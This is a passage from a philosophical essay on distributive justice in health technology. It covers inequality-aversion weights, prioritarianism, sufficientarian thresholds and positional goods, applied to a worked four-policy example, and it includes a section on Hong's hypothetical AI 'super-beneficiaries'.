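Across countries, the medians range from 3.52 in Norway to 27.16 in Australia. A review of 15 British studies, *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, found clear aversion to health inequality in eight, none in two and mixed evidence in five. One study that implied a weight of 166 used face-to-face interviews, where people may want to look generous, and had no explanatory video. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* shows that the weight also depends on how health is scored. With ε fixed at 10, the weight on the most deprived group ranges from 4.8 to 21.7 across measures.

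More fundamentally, people may not have a stable ε at all. Norwegian respondents in *Inequality Aversion in Health* completed two sets of tasks with different starting gaps, and the ε values implied by their answers did not generally match. For income, *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports that experiments on transfers from rich to poor imply values close to zero, while choices between whole income distributions imply much larger ones.

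Respondents' motives are also unclear. Someone who favours the poorest fifth may want to help people in bad health, narrow the gap, or make up for poverty. The Dutch survey isolated the last motive by asking the same questions about unlabelled groups and then about rich and poor. The median answer was the same both times, and about half of the respondents gave low income no extra weight. *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti) reports a British experiment that drew a similar distinction and found slightly stronger aversion when the gap followed income. No survey of this kind separates priority from equality, because a prioritarian and a moderate egalitarian could give identical answers.

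*A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results* proposes reporting the value of ε at which the choice between two policies flips, such as the 0.5 and 1.3 here. An official then only has to judge whether the public's concern for the worse off is plausibly above or below that value, which is easier than defending an exact weight.

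### Absolute priority and the genetic difference principle

As ε grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the position of the worst off. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next worst off, and so on. Both rules choose targeted provision in the example because it gives the bottom group 45, the highest score under any policy.

They differ from ordinary prioritarianism in allowing no loss to the worst off, however much others would gain. Suppose engineers improved the universal version so that the groups ended up at 44, 90 and 110. Leximin would still require targeted provision, which leaves the groups at 45, 52 and 80, even though the worst off gain one point and the other two groups lose 68 between them. A prioritarian using log w or −1/w would choose the improved universal version.

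Rawls's difference principle is close to maximin, but it governs social and economic inequalities and measures how well off people are by goods such as income and wealth, not by welfare. Rawls's principles of equal liberty and fair opportunity take priority over it, so a society may not restrict basic freedoms to raise the incomes of the poor. Applied loosely to the four policies, the difference principle would rank open sale above withholding, since the worst-off group gains a point, but would rule out open sale once either of the other two policies became possible.

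*The Genetic Difference Principle* (Farrelly 2004) extends the idea to genes. In its strict form, the principle requires inequalities in the genes important to health and vigour, intelligence and imagination to be arranged to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Farrelly thinks this is too strict when money is short. If a government can either improve public schools or pay for genetic enhancement of intelligence for the least endowed, the strict principle requires the enhancement even if it helps that group only slightly more than better schools would, and even though better schools would also help children with good genes and poor parents. The principle also ignores people who need surgery or vaccines, and it might even justify compulsory genetic treatment before birth.

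Farrelly therefore replaces "greatest benefit" with "greatest reasonable benefit". Under this lax version, the genetically disadvantaged get less priority the closer their condition is to normal functioning, and officials must weigh that priority against other needs and against parents' reproductive freedom. Officials may limit that freedom only for a pressing aim, and only by means that are likely to work, restrict it as little as possible and impose no greater burden than the benefit justifies.

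Critics could say that "reasonable" leaves everything open. Farrelly answers that this indeterminacy is the principle's strength because it forces people to face trade-offs. This is only partly convincing, because the word plays the same role as ε in the formula. An official choosing between the schools and the enhancement still has to decide how much a gain to the worst off is worth. Farrelly's examples settle the easy cases, such as choosing gene therapy to prevent cancer over a tax cut for the wealthiest. The principle also fits embryo selection badly, because picking a healthier embryo does not make any badly off child better off.

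### Whether cognitive enhancers help people below the average most

Choosing between giving priority to the worse off and maximising the total benefit would be easier if a treatment did most for those who start lowest. Dunlop and Savulescu (2015), in *Distributive justice and cognitive enhancement in lower, normal intelligence*, claim that most cognitive-enhancing drugs work this way. They call this an "inverted U effect", in which the gain grows the further a person's intelligence lies below the mean. Their examples include modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, and methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders. If they are right, offering such a drug to everybody would have much the same effect as targeted provision, without the need to test anyone's intelligence. They add that prioritarians could support selective access, universal access or even access mainly for people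 of average or higher intelligence, though the last would make sense only if those people used the drug in ways that helped the worse off.

The evidence for the claim is thin. One cited study tested modafinil on student volunteers, and its title says only that the effects "may depend on IQ". Students are a poor guide to people with IQs in the 70s and 80s, the group the argument is about. The inverted U has better support for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, since both too little and too much impair working memory. But people with low dopamine activity don't always have low intelligence, and people with low intelligence aren't always badly off.

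*Not so smart?* (Bowman et al., 2023) later tested methylphenidate, modafinil and the stimulant dextroamphetamine on healthy volunteers, who had to solve hard puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a knapsack. On the drugs, people spent more time and took more steps but found less valuable solutions than on placebo. Differences in productivity between them shrank and even reversed, with above-average performers falling below average and below-average performers rising above it. The paper attributes this to more random problem-solving. The drugs therefore narrowed the gap partly by making the better performers worse, which a prioritarian does not count as a benefit. The experiment also did not recruit people for low intelligence, so Dunlop and Savulescu's claim about that group remains largely untested.

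### A choice that affects only one person

In 2009 Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued that the priority view goes wrong when a choice affects only one person. In their example, someone is equally likely to develop a mild or a severe condition and must choose between two treatments before finding out which it will be. Each treatment works for only one of the conditions.

Suppose the person is equally likely to end up at 20 or at 80. Drug A would add 10 points in the bad case, and drug B would add 12 in the good case. A's expected gain is 5 points and B's is 6, so someone who cared only about this person's interests would choose B. A prioritarian using log w would choose A, since the gain from 20 to 30 counts for almost three times as much as the gain from 80 to 92. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this hard to justify, because the choice affects nobody else, and the same person bears the risk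 and gets the reward.

Now suppose there are two people, one certain to be at 20 and the other at 80, and only one drug is available. Most people would favour A. The person at 20 has a complaint if B is chosen, and someone else's gain does not make up for it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that what matters is how people's claims compare. The priority view cannot explain the difference between the two cases because it depends only on absolute levels, which are the same in both.

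Prioritarians can accept the verdict. A doctor or a government acting for someone else may have reason to be more cautious than maximizing that person's expected welfare would require, because a benefit matters more morally in a life that has gone badly. This reply is most plausible when the bad outcome is terrible and the patient has expressed no view, and much less plausible when an informed adult asks for drug B.

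Or they can apply the formula to each person's expected welfare instead of the final result. The single patient then gets B, because an expected score of 56 beats one of 55. But this version has a problem with groups. Imagine two people, one of whom is certain to end up at 20 and the other at 80, with even odds as to which. Each has the same expected scores as the single patient, so the formula again picks B for both. One is then certain to end up at 20 and the other at 92, when they could have been at 30 and 80. A health service planning to give a preventive drug to millions of people would face something close to this, since it can predict how many will become ill but not who.

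### Beings who gain far more from every resource

Giving extra weight to the worse off is supposed to stop a society from giving everything to whoever benefits most from it. Robert Nozick made this worry famous with the "utility monster", a being that turns resources into welfare so efficiently that maximising total welfare means giving it everything. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) asks what happens if future AI systems are like this. Hong calls them "supers", short for super-beneficiaries, and assumes that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten of them, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Hong sets aside the open question of whether AI systems can have welfare at all.

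Ordinary prioritarianism slows the replacement of humans by supers but does not prevent it. With a square-root function, a human with a welfare of 1 contributes 1 to the weighted sum. Ten supers living on the same resources, each with a welfare of 100, contribute 10 each, or 100 together. Total welfare rises 1,000-fold and the weighted sum only 100-fold, but the replacement still counts as an improvement. So does each further replacement, until no humans are left. Hong notes that even a rule giving no value to welfare above the best human level would not prevent this, because ten beings at that level still count for more than one.

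Hong's answer is to add up the welfare of all humans and of all supers separately, apply the concave function to each total, and then add the two results. This treats each group as ordinary prioritarianism treats an individual, so additional welfare for supers counts for less as their total grows. Humanity's share again depends on the function. With the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. With the logarithm, each group gets half. With −1/w, humans would get about 97%, because supers need so little to do well.

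Hong combines this with the principle that creating a new group does not make the world better. It follows that there is no duty to create supers, and that once they exist, wiping out humanity would make things worse. However, many outcomes become impossible to compare. For example, a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one with humans and supers. Splitting a population into two groups by oppressing one of them would not count as making things worse either, which Hong admits is unsavoury.

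The theory also depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everybody belongs to one group, the case for replacement returns. Hong suggests counting groups whose differences help explain large gaps in welfare, but says that we cannot judge which groups matter independently of judging what shares are fair. The theory therefore offers little to persuade someone who doubts that humanity deserves a protected share.

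The theory can also fail to prioritise individuals who are badly off. Hong imagines a few extremely well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If that population is large enough, its total welfare is higher than the royals', so the theory may favour creating one more royal with a merely decent life over doubling the welfare of everyone in the population. Hong considers giving less weight to a group's size when measuring its welfare, but also considers accepting the result, since a rule that always favoured the masses might require humans to give everything to insects.

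## The sufficientarian answer: bring everyone up to enough

On the prioritarian view, a millionaire has a slightly stronger claim to help than a billionaire. Sufficientarians find this implausible, and many see no reason to prefer the millionaire once both have enough.

The modern debate began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that gaps between people would not matter morally if everyone had enough. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* explains that Frankfurt thought the harms people blame on inequality come from insufficiency. If a woman cannot afford a dementia drug, the harm to her is the dementia, which would be just as bad if her neighbours could not afford the drug either. Frankfurt also pointed out that equal shares can be disastrous when there is not enough to go round. If ten people each need five units of something to live and only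 forty units exist, giving everyone four units kills all ten, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight.

Frankfurt defined "enough" money as an amount that a person is content with, or could reasonably be content with. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012) quotes Frankfurt's remark that having enough means "meeting a standard rather than … reaching a limit". People with enough may still be unhappy and may still enjoy having more, but they cannot reasonably blame what is wrong with their lives on a lack of money.

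### The positive and negative theses

Paula Casal's article "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) separates two claims in sufficientarianism. The positive thesis is that it matters greatly that people live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that egalitarian and prioritarian principles do not apply above that threshold. Most egalitarians and prioritarians can accept the positive thesis, so they disagree with sufficientarians mainly about the negative one.

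Casal's best-known counterexample is a hospital that has already given every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a huge donation that pays for visitors' rooms, delicious meals and the best of world cinema, and its administrators arbitrarily give all these luxuries to a few patients. Casal thinks this is unfair, even though every patient has enough.

The four policies raise the same problem if the threshold is 20, because everyone then has enough before the treatment exists. A defender of the negative thesis could not object to open sale on grounds of justice, however unevenly it spreads the gains. They also could not say that justice favours the universal basic version over withholding. They would have to appeal to some other value, such as total welfare.

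Some sufficientarians accept this indifference. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, cites David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen, who find it plausible once people are "free from duress". The indifference is easier to accept if the threshold is high. According to Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

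### Why concern might stop or change at the threshold

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), the philosopher Roger Crisp argues that priority for the worse off should run out. He imagines a choice in Beverly Hills between giving fine wine to 10 rich people, which would raise each one's welfare from 80 to 82, and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people, which would raise each one's from 90 to 92. He finds it absurd to favour the rich so strongly that the number of super-rich people stops mattering. Even if the groups were the same size, he sees no reason to favour the rich merely because they are worse off.

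Crisp also argues that prioritarians can neglect the badly off. Suppose a point of welfare counts 100 for someone at level 1, 99 for someone at level 2, and so on, down to 1 for someone at level 100. Ten people at level 1 are in severe pain, and relieving it would raise each of them by 50 points, which is worth 3,775 per person, or 37,750 in total. Giving a very good chocolate to 15,000 people at level 98 would raise each of them by one point, worth 3, for a total of 45,000, so the prioritarian would have to favor giving out the chocolates. Other weights would change the figures, but if each point at level 98 has some fixed positive value, giving chocolates to enough people will always outweigh relieving the pain.

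Crisp's solution begins with an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who considers everyone's position and has no favourites. The spectator feels compassion for the badly off, and the compassion stops when a person has enough. From this Crisp derives the Compassion Principle:

- Benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority, as long as they are not trivial.
- Among people below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off they are, the more of them there are, and the larger it is.
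- Above the threshold nobody has priority. Crisp suggests that maximising total welfare would be one plausible rule there.

The principle protects the ten people in pain, but absolute priority has a serious drawback. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and a large group is at 26. Under Crisp's principle, raising the one person to 24 takes priority over raising the whole group to 100, however large the group is. Crisp accepts this, arguing that only the person at 22 is an object of compassion. Crisp would also consider giving a contented dog better biscuits for life instead of relieving the pain of 1,000 humans, if the dog's welfare is below the threshold and theirs is just above it.

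Casal objected that it is strange for people to "suddenly plummet" from absolute priority to none when they reach the threshold. Temkin's reply to Crisp, *Egalitarianism defended* (2003), argues that a spectator could feel equal compassion for two equally badly off people, one who brought it on themselves and one who was unlucky, yet only the unlucky one may be entitled to compensation.

Shields offers a less drastic version of the view. On this version, we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and our reasons to benefit them further change once they have enough. Shields calls the second claim the shift thesis. It allows benefits above the threshold to count, and even to outweigh benefits below it. The weight of an extra unit of benefit need not fall sharply at the threshold. It could decline quickly until people have enough and slowly afterwards. The view differs from ordinary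 prioritarianism in that the pattern changes at a particular level, and does so because people at that level have enough.

Timmer goes further and argues that sufficientarians need not accept the negative thesis at all. Timmer defines them by their belief that benefits below some threshold have priority over benefits of the same kind above it, for reasons that do not depend on promoting something else. They can combine this belief with almost any rule for distributing benefits on either side of the threshold. On this definition, Casal's hospital counts against one rule for benefits above the threshold, and sufficientarians can adopt a different one.

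### Three thresholds for the four policies

The table shows how many of the three groups fall below a threshold of 30, 40 or 55, and by how many points in total.

| Policy | Threshold 30 | Threshold 40 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 1 group, 9 points | 1 group, 19 points | 1 group, 34 points |
| Universal basic version | none | 1 group, 5 points | 1 group, 20 points |
| Targeted provision | none | none | 2 groups, 13 points |
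| Withholding | 1 group, 10 points | 1 group, 20 points | 2 groups, 40 points |

If the threshold is 30, the universal basic version and targeted provision both bring everyone up to it, so a strict sufficientarian has no reason to prefer either. Someone who followed Crisp and maximised welfare above the threshold would choose the universal version for its higher total. If the threshold is 40, only targeted provision brings everyone up to it.

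If the threshold is 55, no policy brings everyone up to it, so sufficientarians have to decide what counts as getting closer. Some, like the philosopher Dale Dorsey, hold that an outcome is better if more people reach the basic minimum, whatever happens above and below it. By this rule, targeted provision ties with withholding for worst, because it leaves the middle group at 52, just short of the threshold. Open sale and the universal version each leave only one group short, so they tie for best, even though the worst-off group is at 21 under one and 35 under the other.

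Adding up the shortfalls reverses the result. Targeted provision leaves a total shortfall of 13 points, against 20 for the universal version and 34 for open sale. Crisp would also choose targeted provision with the threshold at 55, since it does more for people below that level and gives most of the help to the group at the bottom.

Maximising the number of people who have enough is most attractive when the threshold marks the difference between life and death, as in Frankfurt's case of the forty units. Timmer (2024), in *The sufficiency theory of justice and the allocation of health resources*, argues that this approach is less convincing for higher thresholds. With a threshold of 10, it favours leaving one person at 1 and another at 10 over leaving both at 9. But Timmer still gives it some weight outside emergencies, because if having enough is valuable in itself, it matters how many people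 reach the threshold.

Minimizing the total shortfall also has a weakness, since it ignores how the shortfall is spread. Timmer compares four people at levels 5, 8, 8 and 8 with four people at 3, 9, 9 and 9. With a threshold of 10, the first group is 11 points short and the second only 10, so the rule favors the second, even though its worst-off person is worse off. A sufficientarian who finds this wrong can give larger shortfalls extra weight, which amounts to prioritarianism below the threshold.

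A very high threshold does not necessarily help the poor. If the threshold were 100, a headcount would rank open sale first, because it is the only policy that brings any group that far. If it were above 120, every group would be below it under every policy, so minimising the sum of shortfalls would be the same as maximising the total, which would also favour open sale.

The shift thesis allows gains below the threshold to have some priority without having absolute priority. In a simple version, each point below a threshold of 40 counts k times as much as a point above it. Open sale is then worth k + 50, since one of its 51 points goes to someone below the threshold. The universal version is worth 15k + 22. Targeted provision is worth 20k + 7, because only the first 20 of the worst-off group's 25 points fall below 40. Open sale ranks first if k is below 2, the universal version if k is between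 2 and 3, and targeted provision if k is above 3. Someone who adopts the shift thesis therefore has to defend both the threshold and the weight.

### Where "enough" lies when technology raises what is normal

New technology makes the threshold harder to set. If most people lived in good health to 120, it is unclear whether someone who died at 85 would still count as having lived long enough.

Crisp defines enough as a level of welfare rather than as the meeting of fixed needs, because in a rich society compassion could still favour transfers to people who are poor but can meet all their needs. Crisp suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough, and plausibly more than enough, for any being, and doubts that the threshold should rise if the spectator learned that trillions of beings elsewhere had far better lives. By this standard, a person who had eighty good years would have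 no special claim to life extension, even if everyone else lived to 150. But the millions of people who now die at 50 or 60 would have a strong claim to ordinary medicine.

Another answer defines "enough" as what people need to take part in society. The German philosopher Thomas Schramme, whose account Timmer follows, wants public health to provide the means to meet basic health-related needs so that every citizen can be included. As technology spreads, people may need more to take part to the same degree. A person who could once manage without a phone may now need one to book a doctor's appointment, and an AI assistant could become just as necessary.

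A threshold can also move with what other people have. The European Union's statisticians, for example, treat people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60% of the national median. Applied to the welfare scores, this rule sets the threshold at 30 before the treatment arrives, because the middle group is at 50. The universal basic version raises the middle group to 62 and the threshold to 37.2. The worst-off group gains 15 points and reaches 35, which is above the old threshold but 2.2 points below the new one.

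If the government weakened the universal version so that the middle group reached only 58, the threshold would fall to 34.8 and everyone would have enough, even though nobody would be better off. Anyone who uses such a threshold therefore faces a form of the levelling-down objection, and can answer it only by showing that other people's gains make life worse for those at the bottom, for instance by lowering their standing.

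Any sufficientarian principle requires someone to set the threshold for having enough. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, complain that philosophers say little about how to do this. They study rules that classify each person as having enough or not, and that allow several ways to qualify, so that somewhat worse health might be acceptable alongside much better education. They prove that an odd number of voters could choose such a threshold by simple majority, without anyone having a reason to vote insincerely, if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it.

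Their rules also have to satisfy separability, which means that whether one person has enough cannot depend on what anyone else has. This excludes setting the threshold at a share of the median. A society could still raise the threshold by voting again after a new technology had spread.

### Adequate health

In health policy, Timmer takes the sufficiency theory to require equal access to adequate health. Setting the threshold too low would keep costs down but leave people to pay for needed care themselves or depend on charity. Setting it too high would let health spending crowd out education, housing and safety, which could itself cause injustice.

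A government that offered a memory drug to everyone would meet the requirement of equal access even if some people turned it down, like the citizens in Bognar's example who distrust enhancement. A sufficientarian who cares about outcomes would still count them as lacking adequate health if refusing left them without it. Timmer prefers access because it leaves more room for freedom and responsibility, but says the rest of the analysis works with either standard.

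Sufficientarianism only partly settles which patients should get rentosertib when the health service can afford it for only half of them. If the aim is to bring as many people as possible to adequate health, doctors should treat the patients whom the drug could bring to that level. This may mean passing over sicker patients whom it would help more but leave well below that level. If the aim is to benefit those who lack adequate health, with extra weight for the worst off, the sicker patients may come first. The choice between these aims again depends on whether the threshold marks something very important, such as breathing without a machine, or an arbitrary point on a scale of lung capacity.

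Timmer concludes that better schools or higher benefits cannot fully make up for a lack of health, because part of the value of adequate health is specific to health. But Timmer also concludes that health improvements above the threshold count for much less, or for nothing under the negative thesis. A government that has to choose between bringing more children to an adequate education and sharpening memories that are already good should usually choose education. Timmer sees this as a safeguard against medicalisation, the tendency to treat ever better health as something everyone ought to want.

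For enhancement, this is more useful than asking whether a product is a treatment. A drug that restored memory after a stroke might be chemically identical to one that raised ordinary memory, but the first would bring people towards the threshold and the second would take them beyond it. Health is still difficult to define, however. If it means normal functioning, the threshold would rise as a memory drug spread. Once most people took the drug, those with today's average memory might count as unhealthy, even if nobody's memory had got worse.

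### The twin-aim theory

The bioethicist Ruth Faden and the philosopher Madison Powers designed their theory with this kind of change in mind. In *Biotechnology, Justice and Health*, they ask when a country must include a new technology in its health system. In their theory, justice has two aims. The first is for everyone to have enough in each of six dimensions of well-being: health, personal security, reasoning, personal attachments, the respect of others and self-determination. The second is to combat patterns of systematic disadvantage that keep some groups from reaching those levels. They consider such patterns unjust even if a few members of the group escape their effects.

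Faden and Powers define enough health as enough for a decent life, which means living through every stage of life without significant disability or suffering that could reasonably be prevented or treated. This standard is demanding, but it does not require everyone to live as long as the oldest person in the world. A treatment of at least moderate value and no more than moderate cost is a likely candidate for public provision. A more expensive or less valuable treatment qualifies only if paying for it would not take away something people need more.

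For respect and self-determination, enough means "nothing less than equality itself". People need to be treated as moral and political equals and to be free from domination, so the theory includes a relational form of egalitarianism, and what counts as enough health can depend partly on how other people are doing.

Their test case is deep brain stimulation, in which doctors place wires in the brain to send electrical currents to groups of neurons. In a 2012 experiment, researchers stimulated regions involved in memory in seven patients with seizures. All seven did better on memory tasks, including some who had no memory problems beforehand. Faden and Powers say that if the technique worked against Alzheimer's disease at a reasonable cost, patients would be entitled to it, because memory loss threatens almost every dimension of well-being.

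For healthy people, they imagine two futures. In one, so many people have enhanced memories that people without them can get only the most menial jobs, cannot understand enough of public life to defend their interests, and feel ashamed. Everyone would then be entitled to the enhancement. In the other, lacking it is like not having gone to an elite university. Enhanced people have advantages, but everyone else can still work, vote, plan their lives and live without shame, so the state does not have to provide the enhancement.

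The same test applies across borders. If everyone in rich countries had enhanced memories and this left poor people elsewhere unable to live decent lives, those people would be entitled to the enhancement too. A sufficientarian with a fixed threshold would not reach this conclusion if the poor had kept their original abilities.

The drawback is that, as Faden and Powers admit, their theory cannot determine how far a technology must spread before the entitlement begins. A government that waited until unenhanced people were confined to menial work would be acting after the damage was done, and training enough surgeons might then take years. The second aim gives the government a reason to act sooner, because a pattern of disadvantage can be unjust before everyone in the group has suffered from it. But officials would have to predict which of the two futures was coming, and the two may look the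 same early on.

### A floor combined with other principles

Many sufficientarians now combine a threshold with other principles. Shields's survey *Sufficientarianism* (2020) argues, against Frankfurt, that the view is more plausible if it makes room for values such as equality.

The simplest combination is to secure a floor first and then apply another rule to the policies that achieve it. With a floor of 30, the universal version and targeted provision both qualify. Maximising the total or using a prioritarian formula with log w then favours the universal version, while narrowing the gap or using a prioritarian formula with −1/w favours targeted provision. With a floor of 40, only targeted provision qualifies, so the second rule isn't needed. With a floor of 20, all four policies qualify, so the choice depends entirely on the second rule.

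A strict floor has the same faults as absolute priority. Rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below any reasonable threshold, and bringing the hardest cases up to it could use up all the spare money. Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes the basic idea more loosely, as giving at least some priority to people below the threshold.

Timmer's 2024 article discusses a more detailed mixture, which Wouters and colleagues proposed for health care. Benefits count for more the worse off the recipient is, at every level. They count for even more if the recipient is below the threshold, and lifting someone over it adds a further bonus. This allows for most of the intuitions in the debate, including Casal's about the hospital. But it requires at least three weights and a threshold, and Timmer notes that Wouters and colleagues do not settle how much the bonus should count against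 help for people who will remain below the threshold. Officials could justify almost any of the four policies by adjusting these numbers.

*Welfarism and Continuity in Ethical Theory* (2025) examines prospect utilitarianism, a rival view that Hun Chung proposed in 2017. It keeps the threshold but drops absolute priority. It adds up people's welfare after adjusting it with a curve from the psychology of decision-making, on which gains and losses matter most near a reference point, which Chung sets at the sufficiency threshold. The curve suits lifeboat cases, in which spreading supplies thinly would save nobody, but for the same reason it can favour people just below the threshold over people far below it.

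Others add a ceiling on how much anyone should have, a view called limitarianism. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers why sufficientarians might also accept it. A ceiling of 100 would count against open sale, which takes the best-off group to 120. If a government could transfer the extra 20 points to the worst-off group without loss, that group would rise from 21 to 41 and pass a threshold of 40. In practice, a government cannot take mental ability from one person and give it to another, as it can with income. If it could enforce the ceiling only by denying the best-off group part of the treatment, the worst-off group would stay at 21, which would be a case of levelling down.

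## When one person's gain lowers another's: positional goods

The four-policy example has so far left out what economists and philosophers call positional goods, where one person's gain is another's loss. If a rival takes a memory-enhancing drug and wins the job you both wanted, you have lost something even though your own memory is unchanged. Some philosophers think positional goods settle much of the dispute between egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians, because taking a positional good away from the people at the top can help the people at the bottom.

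### Three definitions

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's idea as a scarce good whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Examples include Old Master paintings, unspoilt countryside and leadership jobs. Hirsch called these goods positional because access to them depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually money or qualifications. When more people want such a good, it may become crowded, as when a quiet suburb fills up, or its price may rise. Employers may also ask for higher qualifications, so people study for longer to get the same jobs. Hirsch thought much of this extra effort was wasted.

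The economist Robert Frank uses "positional goods" for goods, such as houses or suits, whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others in the same category. The comparison need not involve status, as in Tyssedal's example of headphones that sound worse once their owner has tried a better pair.

Most philosophers follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who proposed in 2006 that a good is positional if its absolute value, meaning how much it benefits its owner, depends on how much of it the owner has relative to others. This benefit need not involve envy or pride. Their main example is education, since a degree is worth less to a job applicant when the other applicants have doctorates. They also call health a "latent" positional good because people want it for its own sake, but a healthier applicant can work longer hours and win a job over a sicker one.

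The definitions disagree about ordinary cases:

| Good | Hirsch: nearly fixed supply | Frank: judged by comparison | Brighouse and Swift: value depends on place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the seashore | Yes | No | No |
| Headphones | No | Yes | No |
| Health | No | No | In part |
| High social status | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A memory drug is not positional in Hirsch's sense, because factories can make more pills, but the senior job it helps someone win is positional. In Brighouse and Swift's sense, the drug is positional when used to win that job but not when used to remember a friend's name. Under their definition, it therefore makes more sense to ask which uses of a capability gain are positional than whether the gain itself is.

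### The convergence thesis

Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, uses the name "convergence thesis" for the claim that egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians may all favour an equal, or not too unequal, distribution of positional goods. The argument runs as follows:

1. A positional good is worth less to one person when others have more of it.
2. Taking some of it from those who have most therefore makes it worth more to those who have least.
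3. Prioritarians therefore have a reason to narrow the gap, since doing so benefits the worse off.
4. Sufficientarians have a reason to narrow it whenever the gap leaves somebody without enough.
5. Egalitarians already favour narrowing it.
6. So all three have a reason to favour an equal, or not too unequal, distribution of the good.

For sufficientarians, what counts as enough can depend on what others have. This is easiest to see with wealth. Adam Smith observed in the 18th century that a labourer in much of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Cass makes the same point about smartphones today.

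The thesis gives a new answer to the levelling-down objection, since someone gains when the people at the top lose. Its conclusion is limited, though, because an unequal distribution might leave people worse off with respect to one good but better off overall, as Harry Brighouse noted in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), a blog post with the abstract of an early version of the paper. For example, patients who lose out to doctors in the job market still benefit from having well-educated doctors.

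### Adding a positional term to the four policies

Suppose each group's welfare is its own score minus k times the average score, so that k measures how much other people's gains lower its welfare. If k is 0, each group's welfare equals its score. If k is 1, the three groups' welfare always adds up to zero, so one group can gain only what others lose.

Open sale raises the average score from 50 to 67, so every group loses 17k. The table shows each group's net gain compared with withholding.

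| Policy | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 1 − 17k | 10 − 17k | 40 − 17k |
| Universal basic version | 15 − 12.3k | 12 − 12.3k | 10 − 12.3k |
| Targeted provision | 25 − 9k | 2 − 9k | −9k |

Under open sale, the worst-off group does worse than if nobody had the treatment once k exceeds 1/17, or about 0.06. The middle group does worse only if k exceeds 0.59, and the best-off group gains at any k up to 1. Under the universal version or targeted provision, the worst-off group gains at any k up to 1. A ban therefore serves that group's interests only if the government can arrange neither and has to choose between a ban and open sale.

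In that choice, the principles come closer to agreeing, but their supporters switch to the ban at different values of k. An egalitarian who looks only at the gap preferred the ban from the start. Someone who ranks outcomes by the position of the worst off switches when k passes 0.06, as does a sufficientarian who adds up shortfalls below a threshold anywhere from 20 to 40. A prioritarian's switching point depends on the weighting. If withholding keeps its original scores of 20, 50 and 80, the switch comes at about 0.19 with −1/w and about 0.44 with log w. Someone who maximises total welfare never prefers the ban while k is below 1.

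With k at 0.3, two prioritarians would disagree about whether to ban the sale. Positional effects give every prioritarian a reason to worry about open sale, but the gains to the other two groups may outweigh it. The formula is crude because it assumes that only the average matters and that everyone minds it equally.

### Whether inequality can create better jobs

Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues that education and wealth are not positional in the way the thesis requires. Brighouse and Swift had said that preventing some people from getting doctorates would improve the job prospects of people with master's degrees. Freiman imagines Mary, who has a master's degree, losing a research post to Donna, who has a doctorate. Donna then cures cancer, wins funding and hires Mary for a better job than the one they competed for. Mary's degree is now worth more to her because Donna had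 more education.

The story shows only that growth can help people with less education, but that is enough to refute the claim that it never can. Freiman adds that every good looks positional at a single moment. If a rich shopper outbids a poor one for the last apples at the market, the poor one goes without, but apples are not positional because farmers can grow more.

A good might still be positional in practice if growth were too slow to help people who have less of it. In reply, Freiman cites an estimate that each additional year of average schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's annual growth. If a policy cut average schooling by one year and growth fell from 3% to 2.42%, a worker starting on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career, about 16% of their earnings. Freiman also cites evidence that the poorest fifth of people gain from growth as much as others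 do.

These numbers are a weaker guide to policy than they look. They come from comparing countries, and countries with more schooling differ in many other ways. They also estimate the effect of one year less schooling for the average person, whereas a cap on elite education would affect far fewer people. Freiman calls these criticisms "merely suggestive" until someone makes a detailed proposal.

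In the four-policy example, Freiman's objection implies that open sale would raise the worst-off group's score by more than one point. With k at 0.3, the group loses 5.1 points from the rise in the average, so the treatment's wider benefits would have to raise the group's own score by more than that to leave it better off. A treatment that kept scientists and engineers productive for an extra decade might do so, but one that mainly helped lawyers win cases against other lawyers probably would not.

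Freiman also argues that people who cannot compete in one way will find another. If everyone had the same education, employers might choose between applicants by their achievements in chess, music or athletics, which probably create fewer jobs than education does. In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman makes a similar case against capping what families spend on schooling. Rich parents want to help their own children, and Freiman thinks a cap would lead them to do so in ways that benefit poorer children less. A ban on memory drugs could have the same effect if the families who would have bought them instead paid for private tutors and supported their children through unpaid internships.

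### Making a good less positional

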